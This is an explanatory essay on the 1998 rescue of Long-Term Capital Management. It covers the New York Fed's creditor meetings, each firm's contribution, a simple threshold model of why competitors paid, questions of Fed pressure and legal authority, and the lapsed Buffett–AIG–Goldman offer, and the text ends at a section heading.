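The larger meeting began at about 8:30 p.m. in the Fed's boardroom. Shirreff's *The eve of destruction* lists the chairmen of J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Bankers Trust, Credit Suisse First Boston and Morgan Stanley among those present, along with Corzine and the president of Bear Stearns. People of that rank could commit hundreds of millions of dollars without asking anyone more senior, which saved much time the next day. A participant told Shirreff there was a lot of fear in the room.

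Fisher explained why the Fed wanted to avoid a disorderly close-out. Herbert Allison, the president of Merrill Lynch, then read the terms from a handwritten sheet. He thought LTCM needed $4 billion to survive even if other traders deliberately bet against its positions. The core firms proposed to raise this from 16 firms at $250 million each. During the meeting, some of their representatives telephoned LTCM to discuss the terms.

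The other firms objected at once to paying equal amounts, because a firm with little exposure to LTCM would pay as much as one that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Corzine replied that nobody could look at LTCM's book that night and say who had the most to gain or lose. To divide the cost by exposure, the firms would have had to show their trades to competitors and agree on what each trade would lose in a crisis that had not happened. The group could apply equal shares immediately, even though they were unfair to some firms.

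The four core firms promised $250 million each that evening, together a quarter of the total. The others were hearing the proposal for the first time and would not commit, despite Corzine's argument. The meeting ended at about 11:00 p.m., and the firms agreed to return at 10:00 the next morning.

### Wednesday, September 23: an interruption and five hours of bargaining

McDonough got back from London at around midnight and spent part of the night telephoning foreign central banks. At about 9:30 a.m. he met the core group. A few minutes before the full meeting was due to start, one of the core firms told him that an investor group was about to bid for LTCM's portfolio. The investors were Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer American International Group and Goldman itself.

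After consulting the core firms, McDonough suspended the talks at about 10:50 a.m. so LTCM could consider the bid. At 12:30 p.m. he learned that LTCM had not accepted it and that the bidders would not extend their deadline. The firms met again shortly after 1:00 p.m. and from then on pursued only the consortium plan.

Most of what the public knows about the next five hours comes from newspaper interviews. The six firms that later supervised LTCM, and LTCM's own executives, declined to testify at the hearing recorded in *Hedge Fund Operations* (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, 1998). The executives whom reporters quoted had reasons to appear public-spirited, so their speeches deserve some caution, though the amounts are easier to check.

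McDonough opened the meeting by saying that it would be best for the markets too if the firms decided freely, in their own interest and without public money. He, Fisher and the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange stayed in the room, and a Securities and Exchange Commission official watched without speaking. The Treasury Department told Congress that it had followed the creditors' discussions but not taken part in them.

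The firms argued at length about whether a collapse of LTCM would endanger the financial system. According to Raghavan and Pacelle, Jamie Dimon of Salomon Smith Barney said nobody could know how large the risk was, so there was no reason to take it. David Komansky, the chairman of Merrill Lynch, conceded that his firm had better uses for the money. Others asked why Wall Street should rescue traders who had got themselves into trouble.

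Then each firm in turn stated how much it would pay. James Cayne, the head of Bear Stearns, refused and at first gave no reason. This alarmed and angered some of the others, because Bear Stearns was LTCM's clearing agent and might have known something about the portfolio that they did not. During a break, Komansky took Cayne aside, and Cayne told him that Bear Stearns was already taking enough risk by clearing for LTCM. Komansky told the others this and said he was satisfied that the refusal did not indicate a hidden problem. Cayne then told the group that the clearing risk was far greater than the contribution they were asking for.

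Lehman Brothers offered only $100 million and argued that its exposure did not justify even that much. Rating agencies had recently been examining Lehman's credit, and Komansky urged the others to accept the smaller sum. Two French banks, Société Générale and Paribas, also paid less than the full share.

The offers came to about $3 billion, roughly $500 million short of what the group now wanted. Allison had asked for even more, $4 billion, the night before. After another break, the larger contributors pressed the reluctant firms for more, without much success. They then covered the gap by raising their own contributions from $250 million to $300 million. Eleven firms each added $50 million, which brought the total, including the three smaller contributions, from $3.075 billion to $3.625 billion.

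The firms reached agreement at about 6:00 p.m., and the executives applauded. By 8:42 p.m. CNNfn's *Hedge fund gets help* (1998) had reported a $3.5 billion deal.

### Who paid and who declined

GAO later listed the contributions, all of them approximate:

| Each firm's contribution | Firms | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase Manhattan, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, Salomon Smith Barney (Travelers Group), UBS | $3,300 million |
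| $125 million | Société Générale | $125 million |
| $100 million | Lehman Brothers, Paribas | $200 million |
| **Total** | **14 firms** | **$3,625 million** |

Eight of the fourteen firms were American and six belonged to European groups, so the New York Fed had brought in several whose main supervisors were abroad.

Bear Stearns and the French bank Crédit Agricole took part in the talks but did not contribute. Cayne's explanation for Bear Stearns is reasonably well documented, although it comes from one newspaper's reconstruction of the meeting. Neither McDonough nor GAO gave a reason for Crédit Agricole's decision, and it is unclear when the bank made it. McDonough testified that two firms had declined by the end of Wednesday's discussion. But two days after the meeting, Lipin and colleagues listed Crédit Agricole as contributing $100 million, which would have made fifteen contributors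 and a total of $3.725 billion. Crédit Agricole may have dropped out after Wednesday, or reporters may have misunderstood its position.

Official accounts also differ on how many firms attended. McDonough told Congress that 13 firms came on Tuesday evening, and Fleming and Liu repeat that number. McDonough told the Federal Open Market Committee that 15 firms were represented on Wednesday. GAO counted 16 firms, the four core firms and 12 others, and Raghavan and Pacelle reported the same total. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the New York Fed called in 13 firms and that they contributed the $3.6 billion, but the list of contributors has 14 firms. The best figure for Wednesday is 16, because it equals the 14 firms that paid plus the two known to have declined. Several firms had probably joined since Tuesday evening.

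### From an agreement to a contract

By Wednesday evening the firms had agreed on how much each would pay and on the main terms, which would give them 90% of the fund and control over how it was run, but they had not signed a contract or paid any money. People familiar with LTCM's finances told Raghavan and Pacelle that without a deal that night, the fund could not have met Thursday's demands for collateral. Yet the money did not arrive until Monday. The agreement evidently kept LTCM going over the next two trading days, probably because many of the firms that could have pushed it into default were about to become its owners.

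LTCM also kept selling what it could, offering Danish government and mortgage bonds and other European securities on Friday, September 25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Capital, in Survival Mode, Begins Selling Assets*. The article already described a consortium of 14 banks as overseeing the fund.

The details took several more meetings to settle. They caused enough trouble that late on Friday the consortium asked the New York Fed to reconvene the heads of the firms, but McDonough refused. Among other things, the firms had to create a company to supervise LTCM, decide how to pay its partners and protect themselves against claims arising from LTCM's past. LTCM's 16 partners and representatives of the fourteen firms signed the agreement on Monday, September 28, and the firms paid in their money the same day.

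## Why did competing firms agree to pay, and how much pressure did the Fed apply?

The fourteen firms that paid for the rescue were competitors, and each would have been better off if the others had paid without it. Their money also protected firms that gave nothing, including Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole. Each firm had to compare the cost of paying with its likely losses if LTCM failed, and guess whether the rescue would go ahead without its money.

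### Was $300 million worth paying?

LTCM's 17 largest counterparties stood to lose an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion directly if it failed. The average loss per firm would have been:

$3 billion ÷ 17 = $176 million

$5 billion ÷ 17 = $294 million

Most contributors paid $300 million, slightly more than the top of this range. If the money had been a gift, the average firm would have lost less by keeping it and accepting its direct losses.

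But the firms were buying 90% of the fund and expected to get at least some of their money back. Greenspan told the U.S. House of Representatives on October 1 that the creditors had calculated that LTCM, and their claims on it, would be worth more in an orderly liquidation than in a fire sale. The real cost to a firm was therefore the part of its contribution that it expected to lose. Paying made sense if:

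contribution × share the firm expected to lose < its losses if LTCM failed

A firm facing a direct loss of $176 million would gain by contributing $300 million if it expected to lose less than 59% of that money. For a firm facing a loss of $294 million, the limit would be 98%.

If LTCM had collapsed, the firms would also have lost money on their own holdings. Many had copied LTCM's trades, and a firm with $10 billion of similar bonds would lose $100 million if their prices fell by 1%. The estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion did not include these losses, which may have mattered more to some firms than what LTCM owed them. McDonough told the Federal Open Market Committee that the firms expected markets to hardly function for a week or two after a collapse.

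Few firms faced the average loss, though, and some could have lost as much as $500 million directly. If the total was $4 billion and five firms stood to lose $500 million each, the other twelve would lose an average of only $125 million each. A firm facing that average loss would still gain by contributing $300 million if it expected to lose a third of its contribution ($100 million), but not if it expected to lose half ($150 million). A firm with little exposure to LTCM had a good reason to pay only if it believed a collapse would damage markets in general, which is probably why the firms argued about that for so long.

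### What happens when some firms refuse

A simplified model, with round numbers close to those in Tuesday evening's plan, shows why the firms could agree and why they might not have. Suppose that LTCM needs at least $3.5 billion to survive and 16 firms are each asked for $250 million, so at least 14 must pay. Each firm expects to lose $100 million of its contribution, and each will lose $300 million if LTCM fails, including losses on its own holdings. If fewer than 14 agree, the rescue is off and nobody pays. Economists call such a rescue a threshold public good, because it benefits everyone, including firms that do not pay, but only if contributions reach a certain total.

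| Number of other firms paying | One firm's loss if it pays | Its loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or 15 | $100 million | nothing |
| 13 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 12 or fewer | $300 million | $300 million |

A firm should pay if exactly 13 others are paying, because the rescue then depends on it. If 14 or 15 others are paying, it does better to refuse. If it expects 12 or fewer to pay, its pledge makes no difference. So if every firm expects the talks to fail, none has a reason to pledge, even though each would be $200 million better off with a rescue.

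If one firm refuses, the other 15 still contribute $3.75 billion, so the rescue goes ahead and the firm that refused saves $100 million. If three refuse, the other 13 contribute $3.25 billion, which is not enough. Those 13 would clearly do better to fill the gap than to let LTCM fail and lose $300 million each, because filling it takes about $19 million more from each firm, of which they would expect to lose about $8 million.

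The number of refusals the group can survive depends on how much of their money the firms expect to recover. In this example they expect to lose 40% of it, or $1.4 billion. Five firms could split that loss at $280 million each and still be slightly better off than if LTCM failed. If the firms expected to lose the whole $3.5 billion, paying would be worthwhile only if at least 12 of them took part. In practice the group would have broken up well before it shrank to five, because each remaining firm would have had to put $700 million into a fund that had just lost most of its capital.

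Two firms refused to contribute to the rescue, three paid less than a full share, and the other eleven raised their contributions to cover the gap. The larger contributors disliked this, but walking away would have cost them more. The reluctant firms presumably knew this, which may be why pressing them for more money had so little effect.

The model leaves out what firms may infer from another firm's refusal. The others could easily have replaced Bear Stearns's $250 million, but its refusal made them fear a hidden problem in the portfolio. If the refusal had convinced them they would lose their whole contribution, the cost of paying in the example would have risen from $100 million to $250 million. After the increase to $300 million per firm, they would have gained nothing by paying. Cayne's private explanation to Komansky may have mattered as much to the deal as any one firm's contribution.

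The model also treats the decision as a single event, but these firms would go on lending to and trading with each other for years. A firm that refused in front of the heads of its main trading partners could expect less help from them if it later got into trouble.

### What the firms said about their reasons

GAO later asked the consortium's members why they had taken part. Some mentioned what a bankruptcy or liquidation might lead to, and others mentioned their own exposure and possible losses. Most said a failure could have hurt many markets and the firms trading in them.

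Greenspan asked McDonough on September 29 whether the firms had thought about their own interests or only about being good citizens. McDonough replied that their talk of a responsibility to the financial system had sounded "rather sincere," but he had no doubt that their firms' interests also strongly motivated them. In a 2001 PBS interview, *William McDonough*, he said that no public official could get the head of a private firm to act against the firm's interests, because shareholders do not pay executives to be patriots.

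Some executives also had their own money in LTCM. Richard Baker, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, worried that they had used company funds to protect their personal investments. McDonough replied that he did not think this had changed any firm's decision, but that he could not know what others were thinking. These investments seem unlikely to have been the main reason, since firms whose heads had no known stake in the fund paid the same $300 million.

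### What the New York Fed added

McDonough told Congress he was "quite confident" that LTCM would have collapsed without the New York Fed. Greenspan said at the same hearing that the same group of firms could conceivably have come together even if the Fed had known nothing about LTCM. The evidence supports McDonough's view. LTCM had spent weeks talking to several of its main creditors, but by September 21 the creditors had still not called a meeting. McDonough explained to the Federal Open Market Committee that they had not found enough of an "identity of interests" to get everyone together.

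No single creditor could easily bring the others together. A firm that called its rivals about LTCM would reveal that it was worried, and they might respond by selling first. Goldman Sachs knew the portfolio better than most, but it was also a creditor, a trader in the same markets and a possible buyer, so other firms had reason to wonder what it wanted from a meeting. The New York Fed had no trades with LTCM and was not trying to buy it. McDonough and John Whitehead, a former head of Goldman Sachs, agreed that only the New York Fed could bring the firms together.

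Before the Federal Reserve existed, a private banker could sometimes bring competing firms together in a crisis. J.P. Morgan called New York's leading bankers to his library during the panic of 1907, and Greenspan and McDonough both cited that meeting as a precedent. McDonough had also held a similar meeting himself. On December 24, 1997, he called the world's major financial institutions to the New York Fed because banks were pulling their money out of South Korea while the International Monetary Fund and governments were lending to it. The group concluded that public money could not keep replacing private money. The banks agreed to reschedule Korea's debts to them and settled the details over the next two or three weeks. When McDonough invited Wall Street firms to the same building nine months later, he therefore had reason to think that the method could work.

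The meeting also showed each creditor how many others were exposed. Baker said he was shocked to hear that many attendees were surprised by who else was there and by how much LTCM had borrowed. A creditor that believes it is one of three or four large lenders may think that a rescue is hopeless, or that it can quietly get out before the others. Once it sees 15 others in the room, it knows it cannot easily get out first and that enough firms are present to share the cost. The creditors could also be fairly confident that no very large creditor was missing, because the New York Fed had drawn up the invitations after LTCM's partners told Fisher's team who had the most at stake.

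The firms had little time because LTCM was short of cash. According to McDonough, everyone at the Wednesday meeting thought the fund would fail the next day unless they announced something. Because the decision makers were already in one place, a firm could not stall by saying it was still waiting to hear from the others.

McDonough also ruled out the Fed covering any shortfall, which gave each firm less reason to hold back. He told the Federal Open Market Committee that he had been happy to call a meeting but had wanted to make it "absolutely clear" that the Fed's money was not available.

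The firms had reason to take McDonough seriously. He had spent 22 years as a commercial banker before joining the Fed, and he thought it helped that they knew he understood their business. Bernanke (2007), in *Drexel Burnham Lambert*, an excerpt from a speech he gave as Fed chairman, emphasized the Fed's credibility with large financial firms in the LTCM case. He noted that when the securities firm Drexel failed in 1990, the Fed's supervision of the main clearing banks and its knowledge of the payments system had helped it address those banks' concerns. This kind of credibility is hard to separate from power, since a bank listens to its supervisor partly because the supervisor is well informed and partly because it can make trouble for the bank.

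### Did the Fed press the firms to pay?

In his prepared testimony, McDonough (1998) told Congress that "no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone." Greenspan said the same. Barney Frank, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, thought they were playing down the Fed's role. He told McDonough that the office he held, and not only his powers of persuasion, had brought about the agreement. Frank also said he would bet that a transcript of their private remarks would show they had been much more active than they now admitted.

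McDonough had described the rescue to the Federal Open Market Committee two days before he testified to Congress, and there is a transcript of that meeting. He gave the committee much the same account, including that the terms were entirely the firms' own. But he was franker about the effect of having himself, Fisher and the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange in the room. He said it was "perfectly clear" that the three had an interest in the firms' reaching a conclusion.

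Officials call the New York Fed's approach moral suasion, which means using an authority's standing, rather than orders or money, to influence private firms. GAO examined the Fed's role for three senators and reported in February 2000 that it had found no evidence of direct pressure on the creditors, apart from the New York Fed's invitation to the core firms to discuss LTCM. But GAO thought a call from the New York Fed may have created indirect pressure, because the Fed supervised some of the firms and played a large part in their markets.

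The firms depended on the Fed in several ways. It supervised three of the fourteen contributors, Bankers Trust, Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan, and later carried out special reviews of all three. Thirteen were primary dealers, which trade government securities directly with the New York Fed, and twelve traded foreign currency with it. At least ten had applications, either at the time or later, that needed the Federal Reserve's approval, including proposed mergers.

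One of these mergers was between Travelers and Citicorp. Travelers owned Salomon Smith Barney, which contributed $300 million to the rescue, and news that the Fed had approved the merger came on September 23, the day the firms agreed to pay. The timing does not show that there was a bargain, since regulators take months to review a merger of that size. But an executive whose company was waiting for the Fed's decision would have been well aware that the Fed was also hosting the meeting.

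GAO's count of applications is weaker evidence than it looks. It combined applications already pending with ones that firms made later, and large financial companies often need a regulator's approval. GAO also relied on interviews with officials and written questions to the firms, and a bank that still had to deal with the Fed every week had little reason to tell congressional auditors that the Fed had bullied it.

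The refusals are better evidence of how much pressure the Fed applied. Bear Stearns was also a primary dealer, and it refused in front of McDonough and the heads of the other firms. Crédit Agricole also declined, and three firms paid less than half of what the others did. If no firm had dared to risk the Fed's displeasure, Bear Stearns would probably have paid.

Bear Stearns, however, was not one of the three firms that GAO listed as supervised by the Fed. All three of those paid in full, but so did eight others, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, so the payments are only weak evidence that supervision made a difference. If supervision had no effect on which eleven of the sixteen firms paid in full, there would still be a 29% chance that all three supervised firms were among them. One of the three, J.P. Morgan, had also helped write the plan, so it needed little persuading.

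Investors' reactions fit the idea that the Fed pressured the banks a little better. The exposed banks' shares fell when the rescue became public, and Haubrich cites Craig Furfine's finding that the contributing banks then paid higher interest on overnight loans. Both reactions would make sense if the banks had made a bad investment to please the Fed, but the news of their exposure could also explain them.

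CNNMoney's *LTCM bailout was Plan B* (1998) reported that the hedge fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller said Greenspan had personally objected to an earlier plan for LTCM and urged a slower liquidation. Greenspan said he had acted on McDonough's recommendation. McDonough's prepared testimony and GAO's letter do not mention this objection. If Druckenmiller was right, the Fed had views on how LTCM should be rescued and not just on whether the firms should meet, but his claim is weak evidence without another witness.

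The strongest pressure McDonough admitted applying was on LTCM. When the fund received a bid from Buffett's group on Wednesday, he told its partners that this was their only offer and that the consortium might never come together. He considered this "as close to the edge" as a senior central banker should go. He did not describe saying anything comparable to the creditors. On the available evidence, the Fed probably did not threaten anyone. No large firm could comfortably ignore its invitation, but the firms that came had some real freedom to refuse to contribute.

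### What legal authority did the Fed have?

New York Fed officials told GAO that they had acted under 12 U.S.C. § 225a, which requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The section does not mention hedge funds, rescues or meetings of creditors. The officials presumably reasoned that LTCM's failure could have made credit scarcer and so cost people jobs. GAO accepted their explanation and described the Fed's authority to act as "very broad."

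The same reasoning would cover almost anything, since the failure of any large company might affect employment. The law as the officials read it therefore gives little guidance on when the Fed should get involved. Kevin Dowd, an economist writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Fed had taken on an open-ended new responsibility without authorization from Congress. Marge Roukema, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, mostly agreed with what the Fed had done, but asked whether it was safe to leave so much discretion to future officials who might have worse judgment. Greenspan and McDonough answered that they had all the powers they needed, which did not quite address her concern.

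Frank raised the related problem that no elected official had appointed McDonough. The twelve regional Reserve Banks are federally chartered but legally private, and the banks in their districts own them. The New York Fed was therefore using public authority to convene a group that included some of the banks it supervised, even though banks also legally owned it.

The New York Fed needed very little legal authority to invite firms to a meeting. It did not order anyone to pay, which would have required much clearer authority, and it did not exempt the firms from any law. James Leach, the Republican chairman of the House banking committee, complained that the Fed had approved a cartel, since fourteen of the world's largest traders would now be running a huge fund together. McDonough replied that the antitrust laws still applied and that the people sent to supervise LTCM would have to be completely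 walled off from their own firms. The six firms that supplied these supervisors relieved them of their ordinary duties but kept paying them.

The Fed also had to consider whether some of the contributors were breaking the Bank Holding Company Act, which it enforces. The act barred banks from owning more than 5% of certain kinds of company, and LTCM had been a large holder of shares. On September 29, a day after the firms had paid, Greenspan asked the Fed's general counsel, Virgil Mattingly, whether the new owners were over the limit. Mattingly was not certain but suspected that the fund had already sold anything above 5%. He added that banks could use an exemption for shares they took in place of an existing debt, even if the borrower had not yet defaulted. The answer suited everyone involved, which helps explain why critics worried about the Fed supervising banks, protecting markets and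 hosting the rescue talks at the same time.

### Why McDonough refused to call a second meeting

On Friday, September 25, with the contract still unsettled, the person presiding over the firms' talks suggested that McDonough call the heads of the firms together again, attend a meeting himself, or send Fisher. McDonough told the Federal Open Market Committee that he answered "None of the above" to these options.

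He said that if he sat there "glowering at people" until they agreed, and they still failed, "then it would be our deal." The public would have held the Fed responsible, and the Fed would have found it much harder to refuse to put in money. In the 2001 PBS interview, he recalled telling the caller that if the firms worked it out themselves, that was fine, and "if you don't, that's life."

The refusal probably helped the negotiations. If the firms had learned that McDonough would come back whenever they got stuck, each would have had a reason to hold out for better terms and let him find a solution. Refusing was also safer than it would have been on Wednesday, because by then the firms had promised specific amounts, newspapers had reported the deal, and any firm backing out would have had to explain why. Still, McDonough took a considerable risk. He believed that a collapse could do immeasurable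 damage, and he was prepared to let the deal fail over what was partly a question of appearances.

Haubrich, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, drew from the episode the general rule that officials should look for the "minimum effective intervention." He placed the meeting between doing nothing and intervening directly. The Fed has taken more direct steps in other emergencies. It lent banks $45 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and relaxed one of its banking regulations after the Penn Central bankruptcy. Even when officials offer only to help arrange talks, he pointed out, they must still choose how much moral suasion to use.

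Haubrich also argued that the rescue worked largely because the firms got the details right. They kept LTCM's managers, who knew the portfolio, gave them a large enough stake to want to sell the portfolio efficiently, and put outsiders in charge of them. This supports McDonough's decision to leave the terms to the firms, because Fed officials had not examined LTCM's books and would have been poorly placed to design them.

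Haubrich thought the Fed might have relied on markets even more than it did, because share prices and overnight lending rates already reflected which banks had dealings with LTCM. That does not really follow, because even if investors know exactly which banks a fire sale would hurt, each of those banks would still do better by selling before the others.

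## What did the deal cost, who gained, and was a better offer lost?

Under the agreement of September 28, 1998, fourteen firms bought 90% of LTCM's fund for about $3.6 billion, and they had their money back by the end of 1999. The fund's original owners lost well over 90% of what they had held at the start of 1998, but did slightly better than they would have under a rival offer that LTCM's partners let lapse on September 23. Critics of the New York Fed have argued that its meeting made it possible for the partners to refuse that offer.

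### What the firms bought

By late September LTCM had about $400 million of capital left. The firms added $3.625 billion and took a share of the fund in proportion:

$3.625 billion ÷ ($3.625 billion + $0.4 billion) = 90%

Each dollar of old capital therefore counted for as much as a dollar of new money, although the old capital would probably have been worthless within days if the firms had not invested. The firms could have asked for a discount. If they had valued the old capital at $250 million, the price in the rival offer, the original owners would have kept about 6.5% of the fund and been about $140 million worse off. One reason to be generous was to give the partners a stake in selling the portfolio well, but about two-thirds of the old capital belonged to outside investors who had no part in running the fund.

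The firms invested through a new company and created a new general partner, Oversight Partner I, with legal authority to run the partnership. GAO reported that it took over general authority from the old general partner, an affiliate of Meriwether's management company. Each firm had a seat on the new partner's 14-person board. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and UBS each sent one person to work at LTCM. American Banker's *Bailout Group Taking Reins Of Hedge Fund, Selling Assets* quoted a joint statement giving these six authority over investment strategy, risk, pay, hiring and dismissals. According to CNNMoney (1998), they also agreed to consider only the fund's financial performance and ignore any effect on their employers. This promise was hard to keep because some of the employers held the same kinds of bonds that LTCM was about to sell.

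The firms committed their money for three years. McDonough told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that they would have loved to leave much sooner. But if they had announced an exit in a month or two, other traders would have known that LTCM had to sell by then, which he called "a fire sale on the installment plan."

Meriwether's team went on managing the portfolio under the six supervisors, for a lower fee. The management company had been charging 2% of capital a year and 25% of profits. It would now get 1% of capital and 15% of any gain above a minimum return, known as a hurdle. Suppose that a $4 billion fund gains $400 million in a year and the hurdle is 5%, or $200 million:

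Old terms: $80 million + 25% × $400 million = $180 million

New terms: $40 million + 15% × $200 million = $70 million

The partners might not keep even the lower fee, because the agreement gave the firms options to buy half of the management company, and all of its ultimate parent, for a nominal sum.

The contract also gave the firms an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses from legal claims, for anything the fund had done up to September 28. In return, the partners got a similar indemnity from the older investment companies through which the original investors held their shares, so an investor who sued the partners might have helped pay for their defense. The same companies paid the management company incentive fees they owed it from earlier years. It used the money to repay loans from the fund and outside lenders, and to settle deferred pay owed to staff.

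### How banks could own part of a hedge fund

A contribution of $300 million bought about 7.5% of the fund. That exceeded the 5% limit that the Bank Holding Company Act placed on the banks in the group, though the act did not cover securities firms such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. The banks relied on an exemption for "debts previously contracted," which the Fed's general counsel, Mattingly, had pointed out. If a manufacturer cannot repay a $10 million loan, for example, the exemption lets its bank take shares in the company instead, because the bank could otherwise lose the whole amount.

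LTCM had not defaulted on anything. At the September 29 Federal Open Market Committee meeting, San Francisco Fed president Robert Parry asked how the exemption could apply. Mattingly replied that the banks had expected the market to move and to lose their position.

This was a broader use of the exemption than usual. A bank normally gives up a debt in exchange for shares, but these banks kept their existing contracts with LTCM and paid new cash for the shares. The argument works only if the new money counts as protection for the old claims, which is probably what Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed meant when he joked that it was "another form of collateral." Mattingly thought some foreign banks might still have reached the 5% limit. His only evidence that LTCM was reducing its own large shareholdings was what he had read in the newspaper.

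### Who got their money back

The fund should have been worth about $4 billion after the firms paid on September 28, but GAO put its value at about $3.8 billion on September 30. If both figures are right, LTCM lost about another $200 million in those two days.

The fund then recovered enough to repay the firms well ahead of schedule. It returned $1 billion in mid-1999, $1.6 billion in September and $925 million in December. GAO's letter dates the first payment to July in a footnote and to June in its detailed answers. The payments total $3.525 billion, which is $100 million less than the firms had put in. GAO mentioned no profit and wrote that the December payment returned the remaining balance of the investment, so rounding probably explains the gap.

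On average, the firms waited about a year for their money. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that paid $300 million gave up about $15 million of interest, far less than the $176 million to $294 million that a large counterparty stood to lose on average if LTCM failed. But the firms also took a serious risk, because a fall of about 5% in the fund's assets could have wiped out their money. Investors marked down the shares of the exposed banks when the rescue became public.

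The original owners' capital shrank from $4.7 billion at the start of 1998 to about $400 million in late September. They got back about $300 million in mid-1999, so they lost around 94%. The investors LTCM had forced out at the end of 1997 did best.

The partners and other insiders had owned about $1.5 billion of the fund's $4.7 billion in capital. A third of the $400 million left in September would have been about $133 million, a loss of more than 90%. Some partners were probably even worse off. McDonough told the Federal Open Market Committee that they seemed to have borrowed heavily to increase their own stakes, and that some might soon be in bankruptcy court. But the partners kept their jobs for a time, and by February 2000 several of them had started a new fund, JWM Partners.

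UBS lost money as one of LTCM's original investors and also paid $300 million toward the rescue. Its old investment accounted for much of a loss that it announced the day after the firms reached agreement. About 60 of LTCM's other counterparties contributed nothing, and LTCM kept honoring its contracts with them.

### Was there really no public money?

McDonough (1998) told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* that "not one penny of public money was spent or committed." He added that nobody had offered, discussed or asked for an actual or implied guarantee. Under questioning, he said the New York Fed had provided a room, coffee and some free sandwiches. GAO also found that the government had committed no money.

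But the Federal Reserve can help investors without lending to them. The day after the firms paid in their money, the Fed lowered its target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks, from 5.5% to 5.25%. It cut the target to 5% on October 15 and to 4.75% on November 17.

One way lower rates could help LTCM was by reducing its borrowing costs. A quarter-point cut would save about $190 million a year on $76 billion of loans. But LTCM also earned interest on the cash it put up to borrow bonds for short sales. That income would fall too, so the net saving was probably much smaller.

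The effect on spreads was potentially more important. If a rate cut made investors less afraid of corporate bonds, the spreads LTCM had bet on would narrow. If they narrowed by a tenth of a percentage point, LTCM would earn about $70 million on every $10 billion of ten-year corporate bonds it had paired with Treasuries.

The September cut would probably have happened without LTCM. Greenspan reminded the committee that Fed officials had talked at their annual Jackson Hole conference in late August about waiting until the September meeting to act. That was before Meriwether told his investors about the fund's losses. Traders also expected several cuts. Peter Fisher showed the committee that traders were pricing in a three-month interest rate of about 4.7% nine months ahead, and that these expectations had begun to build after Russia's default.

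The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1998) give weaker foreign economies and tighter credit at home as the reasons for the September cut. The American economy showed little sign yet of slowing, with unemployment at 4.5% and consumers still spending freely. The members mostly saw the cut as insurance, and several opposed a larger one because it might make the Fed look frightened. They voted before lunch and heard McDonough's report on LTCM afterward. That order doesn't show that LTCM had no influence on the vote, since the rescue had been in the newspapers for days and McDonough himself voted.

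The October cut was more clearly about financial markets. The committee agreed to it by telephone, a month before its next scheduled meeting. Spreads had widened further since September, and securities had become harder to sell. Some members worried that traders would see such a quick second cut as a sign of alarm. Most thought it more likely to calm markets and protect the economy from tighter credit.

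LTCM was trying to sell in these markets, so the October rate cut probably helped the consortium. But the Fed could hardly have made borrowing easier for ordinary companies without also helping a fund that owned so much corporate debt. The minutes contain no evidence that the committee cut rates to help the consortium. LTCM appears in them as a separate item, and the summary of the October call does not mention it.

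McDonough's statement was therefore accurate about spending, loans and guarantees. It did not cover the help the firms got from owning the fund while the Fed was trying to calm the markets the fund traded in. Nobody can reliably estimate that help, because other investors' fears might have eased anyway, and the Fed might have cut rates further if LTCM had collapsed.

Al Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, raised a related concern on September 29. He did not want to second-guess McDonough, but he pointed out that arranging a rescue creates expectations about what the Fed will do next, including on interest rates. An investor could reasonably have guessed that a central bank worried enough to host the meeting would also be willing to cut rates.

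### The offer that expired at 12:30

Greenspan conceded to Congress that the Fed's involvement might reduce the losses of LTCM's original owners, and called this effect "a byproduct, perhaps unfortunate." The main evidence that it did is the rival offer from Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, American International Group (AIG) and Goldman Sachs.

The offer began with a phone call on Friday, September 18, four days before the creditors first met at the New York Fed. Peter Kraus, a Goldman partner, asked Buffett whether he would invest in LTCM. Buffett again said no, but he and Kraus began to discuss buying the whole fund and removing Meriwether's team. They would keep most of the positions and sell them gradually, which Buffett thought could bring a decent profit. Buffett was about to tour Alaska with Bill Gates, so he worked out much of the bid over bad phone connections. Goldman would not put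 in more than $300 million, and Buffett suggested bringing in AIG.

On Wednesday, September 23, the group offered to buy the entire fund for $250 million and immediately add $3.75 billion of capital. Berkshire would provide $3 billion of the $4 billion total, AIG $700 million and Goldman $300 million. A new partnership would have "sole control," with Goldman as administrator.

The fund's capital was perhaps $600 million that morning, though nobody knew for sure, so the group was offering about 40 cents on the dollar. Fortune reported that the group faxed the offer at 11:40 a.m. with a deadline of 12:30 p.m. GAO said the offer arrived at around 11:30. McDonough recalled that the deadline was originally noon.

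Buffett had good reasons to allow so little time. Meriwether could have used a longer deadline to look for a higher bid. Markets were also moving fast, and a 0.3% fall in LTCM's $80 billion of assets would have cost $240 million, almost the entire purchase price. An offer open for a day would have let LTCM accept if prices fell and refuse if they rose.

Meriwether did not accept the offer. LTCM officials told GAO they could not sell the fund without their investors' approval, which they could not get in an hour. Fortune reported that Meriwether spoke briefly to LTCM's lawyer and then told McDonough he had no authority to sell. David Mullins, who knew McDonough from his years at the Federal Reserve, supported Meriwether on the call. McDonough, however, remembered the partners saying they were still checking whether they had the authority.

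Buffett's lawyers had studied the incomplete documents they could get and concluded that Meriwether could make the sale. Buffett's side also thought that a willing seller would have accepted provisionally and dealt with the legal problems later. Buffett believed that the partners simply disliked terms that would leave them with little money and no jobs. Carol Loomis, who wrote the Fortune article, was a longtime friend of Buffett, and her account gives his side in more detail than the partners' side.

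The partners' explanation is plausible. The fund had more than 100 investors, and selling the whole fund is a bigger step than letting new investors in. The consortium's plan left the original investors as part owners, so it may not have needed the same consent. But the explanation was very convenient for the partners, who preferred the consortium's terms.

### Did the Fed's meeting let the partners refuse?

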